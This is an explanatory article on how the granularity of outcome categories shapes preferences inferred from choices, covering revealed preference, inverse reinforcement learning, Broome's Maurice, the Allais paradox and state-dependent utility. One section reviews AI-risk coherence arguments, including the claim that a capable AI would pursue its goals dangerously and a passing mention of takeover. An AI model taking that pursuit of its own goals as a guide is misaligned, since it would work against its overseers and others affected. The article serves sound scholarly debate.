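# How the granularity of outcome categories shapes the values inferred from behavior

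## What is an outcome category, and how are values inferred from behavior?

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often infer what people value from what they choose. An economist estimates from sales receipts how much shoppers care about price, and an engineer estimates from trip records which roads drivers like. They must first decide which results of a choice count as the same. A shopper who buys an apple on Monday and a banana on Tuesday may have switched fruits, or may have bought the ripest fruit on the stall both times. The granularity of outcome categories is the level of detail at which the modeler makes these distinctions. It matters because a person who seems inconsistent or mistaken under one set of categories can seem to have specific preferences under a finer set.

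### Choices, preferences and utility

Each record in a set of choice data contains the options a person had (the menu), the option they picked, and usually some circumstances, such as the date or the price. The pick is hard to interpret without the menu. For example, buying fish in a shop that sells only fish is weak evidence of a taste for fish.

The modeler uses such records to try to infer a preference relation, a ranking made of statements like "this person finds A at least as good as B". The simplest method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) counts X as at least as good as Y if the person ever chose X from a menu that also contained Y. Economists call this approach revealed preference. They usually want the ranking to be complete, meaning that it compares every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least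 as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences, and the usual argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A and pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer. The argument depends on the assumption that she keeps paying however much she has already spent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "far from uncontroversial". Still, most economists treat transitivity as a minimum condition of rational choice, and a cycle in somebody's choices as a sign that something has gone wrong.

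A utility function turns the ranking into numbers, one for each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive, a standard result restated in the Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. In this basic form, only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 10, 1000 represent the same ranking. The numbers also leave out the person's reasons. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values a flu vaccination because she values not having the flu. A utility function can rank both outcomes, but it doesn't record that she values one because of the other.

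Rationalizing a set of choices means finding a utility function under which the person always chose the best available option. Ordinary behavior is hard to rationalize because people don't always choose the same option from the same menu. If someone chooses soup over salad on Monday and salad over soup on Tuesday, a utility function fits both choices only if the two dishes have exactly equal utility. But equal utility seems wrong if the person chooses soup on most days.

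### The logit choice rule

Modelers usually deal with such variation by letting utility govern the probability of a choice. Under the logit choice rule, a person picks option a from a menu with probability

P(a) = exp(u(a)/σ) / Σ exp(u(b)/σ),

where u is utility, the sum runs over every option b on the menu, and σ is a positive number that sets how erratic the choices are. As σ shrinks towards zero, the person takes the best option practically every time. As σ grows, the choices approach a fair lottery among all the options. For any two options the formula reduces to something simpler:

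ln(P(a)/P(b)) = (u(a) − u(b))/σ.

So the modeler can count how often the person picked each option and take the logarithm of the ratio to get a difference in utility. This method gives only differences, since adding the same constant to every utility changes no probability. The scale is also arbitrary, because doubling both σ and every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. Modelers therefore tend to set σ to 1, which means measuring utility in units of the noise in the person's choices.

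Machine learning researchers call the same rule Boltzmann rationality. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a form of "noisy optimality", because good actions are more likely than bad ones but no action has probability zero. The formula does not specify the source of the variation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that some researchers attribute it to something the chooser sees and the observer does not, while others attribute it to error.

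Inverse reinforcement learning extends this inference from single choices to long sequences of choices. The modeler describes the world as a set of states and gives the person a set of actions in each state. Each action leads, with some probability, to a new state. A reward function, the counterpart of a utility function, assigns a number to each action in each state, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from the observed policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning computes a good policy from a known reward function. The logit rule is often used here too, with u(a) replaced by the total reward the person can expect from taking action a now and choosing well afterwards. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million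 Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The problem has no unique solution, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. Rawat and Rust point out that the observed policy is always fitted perfectly by a reward function that gives each action the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes it. The modeler must also list the states in advance, and two situations entered as one state must get the same reward for the same action.

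### Categories, splitting and merging

An outcome category is a set of possible results of a choice that the modeler treats as a single thing to value. Each possible result, described in full detail, belongs to exactly one category, so the categories form a partition. For example, the category "eating soup" includes eating hot or lukewarm soup, alone or in company, in January or in July. A utility function defined on the categories assigns all of these results the same number.

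Splitting (refinement) divides one category into several, each of which can have its own utility, while merging (coarsening) combines several categories into one with a single utility. *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a mathematical treatment of decision problems, represents detailed possible worlds as points on a plane. Someone draws boundaries around groups of points and treats each neighborhood as a single world. Each point lies in exactly one neighborhood, so knowing the point is enough to identify the neighborhood, but knowing the neighborhood isn't enough to identify the point. Similarly, once a modeler has the fine categories and the boundaries, merging only discards distinctions, while splitting "eating soup" requires the modeler to choose a distinction, such as temperature, company, or month.

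In *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, Piermont and Pivato (2024) doubt that there is usually a finest level at which to stop dividing outcomes into categories. A person who prefers "banana" to "apple" in the abstract might reverse the ranking on learning that the apple is a crisp Gala and the banana is over-ripe and dented, and further details could reverse it again. Many outcomes that matter in economics, they argue, are complex enough that any finite description leaves out relevant details, so what an analyst can describe limits which preferences the analyst can identify. Very fine categories can also include distinctions that the chooser cannot make. If each of a thousand cups of coffee has one grain of sugar more than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, but a model with a thousand separate utilities would still distinguish them.

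Outcome categories also have to be someone's way of dividing up outcomes. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) presents a theory of choice in which an agent's outcomes are cells in a partition of "objective" outcomes, and the partition can change from one context to the next. On one of Dietrich's interpretations, the partition is an observer's hypothesis about how the agent sees the world. He lists several grounds for such a hypothesis: how the problem was framed, the agent's own report, the modeler's common sense, neurophysiological evidence, the options that were feasible, and the distinctions visible in the agent's choices. These can conflict, as when a diner sincerely reports that she thinks only of "soup" and "salad" but her choices closely track something else.

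### Soup or salad

Suppose a canteen offers soup and salad every day, and over ten days a customer takes soup seven times and salad three times. With one category per dish and σ set to 1, the logit rule gives a utility difference of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, which is a mild preference for soup. The three salad days count as noise, meaning variation in choices that the model does not explain. The fit is loose, since even the best-fitting utilities give the exact ten-day record a probability of roughly 1 in 450.

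If all seven soup days were cold and all three salad days were warm, splitting each dish by weather produces four categories (soup on a cold day, salad on a cold day, and the same two for warm days), and the choices no longer look noisy. The customer always took soup on cold days and salad on warm days, so the modeler infers two strong, opposite preferences. The logit formula gives no finite number for their strength, because the logarithm of a seven-to-zero ratio is infinite. The modeler therefore needs some prior assumption about plausible utilities to keep the estimates finite.

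The split also changes what the original 0.85 means. If the customer's tastes depend on the weather, 0.85 reflects both those tastes and the local climate. In a warmer fortnight with three cold days out of ten, the same customer would have taken soup three times, and the modeler would have reported a mild preference for salad.

Most people would readily accept the weather split. Hot soup is more welcome in the cold, and a canteen that wanted to please this customer should take that into account.

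Suppose instead that the weather never changed, and that the diner chose soup on the seven days when the menu listed soup first and salad on the three days when it listed salad first. Suppose this pattern continued for a year, too long to be a coincidence. As before, splitting each dish by its position on the menu removes all the noise and yields two strong, opposite preferences, one for first-listed soup over second-listed salad and the other for first-listed salad over second-listed soup.

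Splitting by position on the card is much harder to accept. The soup is the same wherever the card lists it, and a customer who learned of the pattern would probably be embarrassed by it. On that view, she has a habit of taking the first thing she reads, and her choices show only that any real difference in taste is too small to overcome the habit. The 0.85 then measures how often the canteen printed soup first. But the split could be defended if the customer believes that the kitchen lists its freshest dish first, because position then stands in for freshness and following it is sensible. She might also enjoy taking the canteen's suggestion. We can't tell from the choice records which explanation is right, since each predicts the same picks. A modeler who splits by weather but not by position relies on an opinion about what a diner can reasonably care about. The weather split depends on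 that kind of opinion too, but it feels safer because nearly everyone shares the opinion behind it.

### Preference, bias or noise

The customer's switching between dishes therefore has three competing explanations. She may have a fine-grained preference, meaning that what looked like one outcome was really two, which she values differently. She may have a bias, meaning that her choices systematically depart from what would best serve her values. Or the switching may be random error, with no pattern worth modeling. If she has a fine-grained preference, the canteen should give her whatever comes first on the card. If she has a bias, it should find out which dish she likes by some other means. If the switching is random error, its best guess is to serve her soup every day.

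Much of this work assumes by default that deviations from a person's values are random error, which can mislead. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats all deviations as noise will predict the smoking well and infer that the person values it. They built a model that allows for one bias, a pull towards whatever is close at hand, and applied it to a simulated agent who chose a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise, while theirs gave a 59 percent probability that the agent preferred the café.

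That result depends on modeling the right bias, and in the same work, whether the model infers a bias also depends on the outcome categories. Another of their agents, Alice, starts along the shortest path to the café but turns aside and eats at a branch of the donut chain. A different branch was closer to where she started. If both branches belong to one outcome category, her route is hard to explain by preference alone, because a donut lover would have gone to the closer branch and a café lover would have kept walking. The model then has to assume heavy noise or a planner who failed to foresee temptation. Human subjects who had already seen evidence that the agent preferred the café also rated temptation as the best explanation. But if the modeler gives each branch its own utility, Alice may just prefer the farther branch, and the model doesn't need a bias to explain her route. Evans and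 colleagues first assume that the branches are identical, then allow their utilities to differ in a later experiment.

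## Can splitting outcomes make any behavior look rational?

A guest at a friend's house chooses between two pieces of fruit for dessert, and the friend will eat the one she leaves. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples, she politely takes the small one. If each fruit is a single outcome category, no utility function fits all three choices, because the big apple would need a higher utility than the orange, the orange higher than the small apple, and the small apple higher than the big apple.

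Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, uses this example from the economist Amartya Sen to show how new categories can remove a cycle. Taking the big apple is greedy only if it leaves the friend with the small one, so the modeler splits "big apple" into two outcomes, depending on which fruit is left. The guest's ranking, from best to worst, is then the big apple when it leaves an orange, the orange, the small apple, and the big apple when it leaves the small one. All three choices follow from that ranking.

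Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that an observer can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a diner takes nothing when the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. Her preference appears to reverse for no reason if the only categories are "apple" and "nothing", but not to an observer who knows that it is rude to take the last apple.

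Most people know these table manners, so the splits seem reasonable. But splitting outcomes removes a cycle just as well when nobody has a reason to split them.

### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome used a similar case, which Mamou retells, to ask where the splitting should stop. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. He says he would look like a coward if he stayed home to avoid the mountains, but not if he skipped Rome. He therefore wants to split "home" into "home when the alternative is Rome" and "home when the alternative is mountaineering". His choices then fit utilities of 4 for home when the alternative is Rome, 3 for Rome, 2 for mountaineering, and 1 for home when the alternative is mountaineering.

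| Menu | Maurice picks | Utility of his pick | Utility of the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, Rome | Home | 4 | 3 |
| Rome, mountaineering | Rome | 3 | 2 |
| Mountaineering, home | Mountaineering | 2 | 1 |

Before the split, the first and last rows had to give home the same number, which was impossible. Now they don't.

Maurice's story is a reason to split home, but splitting mountaineering or Rome would fit his choices just as well. For example, the modeler could rank mountaineering first when the alternative is home and last when the alternative is Rome, with home second and Rome third. The choice of split changes what a friend should do to give Maurice his favorite holiday. If the modeler has split home, the friend should let him stay in and avoid mentioning mountains, but if the modeler has split mountaineering, the friend should offer him a choice between home and the mountains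 and expect him to enjoy the climb.

### Why labeling always works

The method works for any set of choices. Suppose a person faces a number of menus and picks one option from each, and write c(A) for the option she picks from menu A. The proof needs no other assumption about c. Label every option with its menu, so that the outcome categories are pairs (x, A), meaning "option x from menu A". Then define

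U(x, A) = 1 if x = c(A), and U(x, A) = 0 otherwise.

When the person faces menu A, she can only get outcomes labeled A. Only the one she picked has utility 1, so she picked the best outcome available. The same holds for every other menu, so U rationalizes all her choices.

The canteen customer in the previous section picked different dishes from the same menu on different days. Adding the date to each menu label makes "soup on 3 March" and "soup on 4 March" different outcomes, and any record of choices then fits some utility function.

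Without labels, the same test is hard to pass. Suppose a person has ten options and chooses once from each of the 45 possible pairs, which allows 2^45 patterns of choice, or about 35 trillion. Strict rankings of the ten options can produce only 10! of these patterns, about 3.6 million, so roughly one pattern in ten million is consistent with a ranking. With menu labels, all 35 trillion patterns are consistent with a ranking, because the modeler has replaced ten utilities with ninety, two for each pair, and no utility appears in more than one choice.

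### What has become empty

The proof shows that some set of categories and some utility function can rationalize any person's choices, so knowing that such a set and function exist gives no information about a particular person. If the modeler fixes the categories in advance, the claim that some utility function over them rationalizes the person's choices can still be false, provided that the same fine-grained outcome appears on more than one menu.

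A cycle is a chain of comparisons that ends where it began, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each comparison comes from a single menu, so the chain can pass from one menu to another only through an outcome that is on both. If every outcome is labeled with its menu, no two menus share an outcome, so the comparisons can't form a cycle.

Splitting only home leaves Rome and mountaineering as the same outcomes on every menu, and the cowardice story makes a testable prediction. Suppose Maurice can choose among all three holidays. Staying home would still look cowardly, because he could have gone climbing. If that is what he minds, home should again rank last and he should pick Rome. If he stays home, the observer has to give up the cowardice story or split home again. If outcomes were instead labeled only by menu, there would be no prediction to test, because "home from the three-way menu"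 would be a new outcome without a utility, as would every outcome on any menu Maurice hadn't yet seen.

### Broome's argument against the moderate Humean

In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) argues against a view of rationality named after David Hume. As Broome defines the term, a Humean believes that no preference can be irrational, even a preference for the destruction of the world over the scratching of one's little finger. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, with intransitive preferences as the standard example. Economists usually take a similar position, since they don't criticize people's tastes but do expect them to be consistent.

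To criticize Maurice's cycle, a moderate Humean has to treat home as one outcome or require Maurice to be indifferent between its two versions. Either way, she implies that it would be irrational to prefer one version to the other, but she holds that no single preference is irrational. She must therefore let him split home, and by the same reasoning let anyone split any outcome. Broome concludes that she has no grounds for criticizing any pattern of "practical preferences", the preferences a person could act on, so she has to become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

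Transitivity still applies to Maurice's refined ranking, but only to comparisons he can never face. His choices show that he ranks staying home when the alternative is Rome above going to Rome, and Rome above mountaineering. By transitivity, he must also rank staying home when the alternative is Rome above mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because once mountaineering is the alternative, staying home counts as a different outcome. His four fine outcomes form six pairs. If he only ever chooses between two holidays, he can face three of these pairs, and his choices settle them directly. Transitivity settles the other three, which nobody can offer him.

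The argument is hard to resist for anyone who looks for irrationality in choice records alone, but it is weaker against someone willing to ask Maurice what he was thinking. If it never occurred to him that he might look like a coward, the split describes him wrongly even though it fits everything he did. Broome's solution is to let rationality limit which differences may matter to a person. James Dreier, Philip Pettit and Mamou each answer the problem differently.

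### Shah's version for sequences of actions

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI ran into the same problem with coherence arguments. These arguments are meant to show that an agent should maximize expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to these arguments, an agent that does anything else follows a strategy that it could improve on in some situations without doing worse in any. Some researchers inferred that a highly capable AI would look like an expected utility maximizer and would be dangerous because it would pursue its goal so effectively.

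Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected that every possible agent already looks like an expected utility maximizer. Suppose an observer knows an agent's whole policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history of the universe up to that moment. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

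The agent gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum, and an agent with any other policy gets less.

This is the menu-labeling proof with histories as the labels instead of menus. A history contains everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions, so no history repeats, and therefore no outcome labeled with its history recurs.

The construction has to be modified if the agent's actions affect how long it survives. For example, a robot whose policy is always to twitch might be under a shelf that will crush it in ten steps unless it moves aside once. If it moves, it can then twitch for another thousand steps. Moving aside loses one point and gains a thousand, so twitching under the shelf no longer maximizes the total. The fix is to give the robot zero at every step after it first departs from the policy.

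Shah gives as examples a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. Each maximizes expected utility for some utility function, but none seems to be trying to achieve anything. The stamp collector from the previous section, who paid thirty cents to end up with her original stamp, can be defended in the same way, since she may have wanted that series of swaps. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to paying for a flight to Paris and then for a flight home. The traveler ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't tricked her.

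Shah accepts that expected utility theory can be more interesting when outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, which can recur, unlike whole histories. But he points out that a utility function over snapshots can't represent everything people care about, and that there is no reason to assume an AI would have one. The stamp collector has lost thirty cents for nothing if outcomes include only her final stamp and money, but she may have bought exactly what she wanted if they also include how she got there.

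### Replies to Shah

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's construction but thinks it misses the point, which is whether a utility function is a good way to predict the system. A programmer could predict the twitching robot with a program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modeled the whole world and searched for the action with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. For a chess program, though, asking which move is likely to win is usually much easier than working through the code by hand. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior treats it as maximizing expected utility. The choice of programming language changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount.

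Shah replied that many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry about their laptops taking over the world. This seems a sound objection to defining goals by what is easiest for a particular observer. It is weaker against the shortest-program version, which doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about laptops. Still, a short program can predict choices without correctly describing what the chooser values, and a no-free-lunch theorem limits how far simplicity alone can help in inferring values from choices.

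Grace objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, while people worried about AI want to know what is likely. Coherence can make some behavior more probable without ruling any out. Grace also objects that coherence is a relation between an agent's behavior and its actual preferences and beliefs, so a utility function made up by an outsider can't show that the agent is coherent. Suppose a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week for a membership without the mornings. An observer could explain this by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to things. But if it actually wants a good membership and wants to save its owner money, its choices work against its own preferences, which gives it a reason to change.

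On this view, incoherent agents tend to change in some directions more than others. Grace imagines an agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen. She thinks it will more likely settle on twelve than come to want one exact sequence of trades. But an agent that values red balls at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already consistent, so it has no such reason to change. Whether an agent has this reason to change therefore depends on whether the agent itself treats "red ball on Tuesday" as a separate outcome.

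Grace tentatively suggests that something inside an agent counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. An observer who applies that test has to decide which outcomes are the same across those circumstances, which again means choosing categories. Her argument is more useful where there is evidence besides behavior, such as knowledge of how the agent works inside. Grace is also cautious about how strong the pressure toward coherence is, since humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

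Other critics have appealed to full counterfactual behavior, arguing that everything a system would have done in other situations is harder to explain away than what it happened to do. But more choices don't help by themselves. The menu-labeling proof already allows for a choice from every possible menu, and Shah's construction already includes an action after every possible history. Counterfactual choices become informative when the observer also fixes a set of outcomes that recur in them. For example, the outcomes for a bacterium swimming in search of food could be combinations of food gained and energy spent. The observer can move the food around and check whether the bacterium always picks the same one of two combinations. If it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, no utility function over those combinations fits unless it assigns them equal utility.

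The philosopher Adam Bales draws a similar lesson about predicting AI. If all behavior maximizes some utility function, knowing that a future AI will behave like a maximizer doesn't help us predict what it will do. A forecaster also has to narrow down which utility functions the AI could have, perhaps by studying how current systems work or by arguing that capable agents tend to have simple goals. Either way, the forecaster needs substantial knowledge about AI, which the coherence argument had seemed to make unnecessary.

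Bales also doubts that the pressure to avoid being exploited would make an AI fully consistent. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even when every member's own preferences are transitive, and companies with such boards survive in competitive markets. He adds that finer preferences are probably harder to keep consistent. This is compatible with the labeling result. More outcomes give an observer more freedom in inventing utilities, but they also give an agent that really has a preference between every two outcomes more chances to contradict itself, since four outcomes make 6 pairs and forty make 780.

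One proposal from the debate bases the categories on the processes that shape agents, merging any two histories of the world that no such process is likely to tell apart. Nobody training or selecting a robot is likely to care whether it twitches in one random sequence or another, so both histories fall into one category and must have the same utility. Shah's utility function violates this by giving 1 to one sequence and 0 to the other. Under this proposal, saying that an agent maximizes utility is no longer vacuous, but only because the proposal includes an empirical claim about what trainers and competitors care about.

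The debate has continued into 2026, partly over that empirical claim. Defenders of coherence arguments point out that developers reward AI systems for the results of long tasks, so a system that trades in circles will get poor scores. Critics agree that such training could produce systems that care about outcomes, but they think this is a fact about training that coherence arguments can't establish. One critic imagines a class of teenagers on a play stock market who don't care about their fake money and just want the prices to show funny numbers. They would pass up easy profits, and an observer who counted only money would think they were making mistakes. A defender replied that these students would soon run out of money, and that students who traded consistently for profit would then dominate the market.

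## What happens when choices involve risk or mistaken beliefs?

In the fruit and holiday examples, each option had one certain result. A risky option has several possible results, so the modeler must infer both how much the chooser values each result and how likely she thinks it is. The standard model combines the two into expected utility, the average of those values weighted by probability. If nobody has told the chooser the probabilities, the weights are her subjective probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* describes as degrees of confidence. By splitting outcomes, a modeler can explain away both inconsistent attitudes to risk and false beliefs.

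### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to expected utility in the early 1950s. In it, a person chooses between gambles A and B, then between C and D. She could draw one of a hundred numbered tickets to determine the outcome of each gamble.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
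| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because a certain million is too good to risk, and then choose D, because 10 percent is almost as good a chance as 11 percent and the prize is much bigger. (Allais's own prizes were 100 million and 500 million French francs.)

No utility function over the three outcomes fits both choices, as Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, show with a little algebra. Choosing A over B requires

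u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0),

where u(1) is the utility of one million. Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing D over C requires 0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0). Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives the opposite inequality.

For example, suppose winning nothing has utility 0, winning one million has utility 1, and winning five million has utility 1.2. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.12 + 0.89 = 1.01, while C is worth 0.11 and D is worth 0.12. A person with these utilities should choose B and D. Lowering the utility of five million to 1.05 makes A better than B, but it also makes C better than D.

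### Two kinds of nothing

Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 wins nothing when she could have had a million for certain, and she may deeply regret it. She would have less to regret if she chose D and won nothing, because she would probably have won nothing anyway. The modeler can therefore split "nothing" into plain nothing, with utility 0, and nothing after passing up a certain million, with utility r.

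B is now worth 1.01 + 0.01r, which is less than A's 1 whenever r is below −1. C and D are worth the same as before, so a person with such a low r maximizes expected utility by choosing A and D. With these utilities, regret has to lower her utility by more than winning a million would raise it. The amount of regret needed depends on how much she values the larger prize, because she prefers A to B only when r < 11 − 10u(5). If five million has utility 1.11, r only has to be below −0.1, but if it has utility 2, r has to be below −9.

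This split makes predictions, unlike the menu-labeling proof, because it adds one outcome that can recur on other menus instead of giving every outcome its own label. Suppose r is −2 and the person can have a certain million or a gamble that pays five million but has a probability p of paying nothing. The model predicts that she will take the gamble if 1.2(1 − p) − 2p > 1, which holds when p is below 6.25 percent. If she refuses it when p is 5 percent, the modeler has the wrong utilities or the wrong split.

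The split also depends on what she would regret. Suppose she chooses D and draws ticket 1, which would have won her a million with C. If she regrets this as much as getting nothing from B, D is worth 0.12 + 0.01r, which beats C only if r is above −1. But A beats B only if r is below −1, so the contradiction returns. To avoid it, the modeler has to assume that giving up a certain million hurts more than giving up a ticket that would have won one, or that she never learns what C would have paid. Allais's original lotteries had probabilities but no tickets, and Baccelli and Mongin warn that adding tickets changes the problem.

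### A taste or an error?

John Broome, who told the story of Maurice's holidays, defended splits of this kind in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his view, two results are different outcomes if a feeling such as regret gives someone a good reason to prefer one to the other, so the preference need not violate expected utility theory.

Baccelli and Mongin reject this defense. They think it proves little, because an axiom gets no support from a case it no longer applies to, and they find that people who use it often leave the redescription incomplete. They also tried to rebuild the regret explanation with existing formal theories of regret and disappointment. The axiom at stake is independence, which holds that if someone prefers one lottery to another, she should still prefer it after both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. Their rebuilt explanations could keep independence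 or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. The ticket 1 calculation illustrates the difficulty simply, since applying regret evenly to both choices keeps the arithmetic of expected utility but loses the pattern that regret was supposed to explain.

Allais had another reason for his choices that doesn't involve regret. He thought that a 1 percent chance of nothing matters more when it is the only bad chance in a gamble than when it is added to an 89 percent chance of nothing. On this view, the person cares about the gamble as a whole, and attaching a feeling to a single result doesn't capture that. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a similar theory, in which a rational person may give a gamble's worst results more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. Her theory permits choosing both A and D without splitting any outcome into finer categories.

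What an adviser should do depends on which explanation is right. Suppose he secretly picks between A and B for a client with the utilities above, and she will never learn what he turned down. If she chooses A only to avoid regret, he should pick B, which is worth 1.01 to her when she has nothing to regret. If she dislikes a lone chance of nothing in itself, he should pick A.

The choices could also be a mistake. According to *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020), Allais put a version of the problem to the statistician Leonard Savage over lunch at a Paris conference in May 1952. Savage had just presented his theory of expected utility there, and his answers violated it. He could have kept both answers by splitting the outcome "nothing". Instead he pictured the gambles as tickets and noticed that tickets 12 to 100 don't affect the comparison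 within either pair. On the first eleven tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. He kept his choice of A, switched from D to C, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

Savage's change of mind is good evidence about his own preferences, but it doesn't give an economist a way to correct other people's. Dietrich and colleagues point out that repairing inconsistent preferences requires knowing which preference to change, and the inconsistency alone doesn't settle that. Savage would have been just as consistent if he had kept D and switched from A to B. Allais never accepted that the choices were mistaken. Mongin (2019) argues that Allais meant the paradox as a claim about what a rational person may do, and that decision theorists began treating it as a finding about what people actually do only in the late 1970s.

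### The bettor who thinks tails is due

Allais told people the probabilities, so their beliefs weren't in question. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin consider a person whose beliefs may be wrong. She bets on a fair coin that has just come up heads three times. One bet pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and the other pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She takes the second, although it pays $102.50 on average and the first pays $105. After three tails, with the payoffs for heads and tails swapped, she again accepts a lower average payoff, this time to bet on heads. If she hasn't seen any flips, she takes whichever bet pays more on average.

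The natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. If she cares only about her average winnings, her choice after three heads shows that she puts the probability of tails above 7/13, or about 54 percent.

But her choices also fit a correct belief combined with an odd taste. If we split "$120" into "$120 won on heads" and "$120 won on tails", we can suppose that after three heads she values a dollar won on tails more than 7/6 times as much as a dollar won on heads. She can then know that the coin is fair and still prefer the same bet, because her extra enjoyment of winning on tails makes up for the lower average payment.

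Anyone who wants to help her has to choose between these explanations. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine offering her either a pair of bets on the coin that has just landed heads three times, or the same pair on a new coin with one payment in each bet reduced by a dollar. She would pick the better bet with the new coin and average $104.50, against $102.50 with the old one. If she believes the gambler's fallacy, she is better off with the new coin, although she may well ask for the old one because it seems more predictable. If instead she enjoys winning on tails after a run of heads, replacing the old coin may spoil her fun.

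### State-dependent utility

The coin example involves state-dependent utility, where the value of a result depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. Splitting soup by weather in the canteen example used the same idea. If a modeler puts no limit on this dependence, choices no longer determine which probabilities the chooser assigns to the states.

To see why, write p(s) for the probability she gives to state s, and u(x, s) for the utility of result x in that state. An option that gives x(s) in each state has expected utility

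Σ p(s) u(x(s), s).

Now pick any other set of positive probabilities q(s), and define v(x, s) = p(s) u(x, s)/q(s). The q's cancel, so

Σ q(s) v(x(s), s) = Σ p(s) u(x(s), s).

Every option has the same expected utility as before, so the two descriptions predict the same choices from every menu. The choices depend only on probability times utility. In the coin example, raising the odds of tails to 7 to 6 has the same effect on choices as keeping the odds even and making dollars received on tails worth 7/6 as much.

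More careful questioning about bets can't by itself separate beliefs from tastes. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), a chapter by Kőszegi and Rabin, describes a procedure for measuring exactly how likely a bettor thinks tails is. The experimenter draws a number r between 0 and 1, and the bettor chooses between winning a dollar with probability 1 − r if tails comes up and winning a dollar with probability r if heads comes up. If she thinks tails has probability p, she does best to bet on tails whenever r is below p, so the point at which she switches reveals p. In the chapter's hypothetical example, the bettor switches at 0.55 after six heads. But she would also switch at 0.55 if she believed the coin was fair and valued a dollar won on tails 1.22 times as much as one won on heads. The procedure measures beliefs only if the value she places on a dollar doesn't depend on how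 the coin lands. This is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some feature of the situation doesn't directly affect what she values.

That assumption is reasonable for coin flips, where Kőszegi and Rabin call the alternative preferences "wacky", but much less safe for events such as a house fire. Suppose a homeowner pays $10 for a policy that pays $1,000 if her house burns down, and the real risk is half a percent. She may think the risk is at least 1 percent, or she may know the real risk and expect money to be worth about twice as much to her if she has just lost her home. In the second case, an economist who treated "$1,000 after a fire" and "$1,000" as the same outcome would wrongly conclude that she overestimates the risk.

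Kőszegi and Rabin also argue that the gambler's fallacy is a better theory than a special taste for money won on tails, because it carries over to new situations. After three heads, their bettor prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If she thinks tails is due, she is accepting one fewer fruit to make oranges more likely, so she probably likes oranges better. If we assumed only that she had a special taste for money won on tails, we couldn't infer which fruit she prefers.

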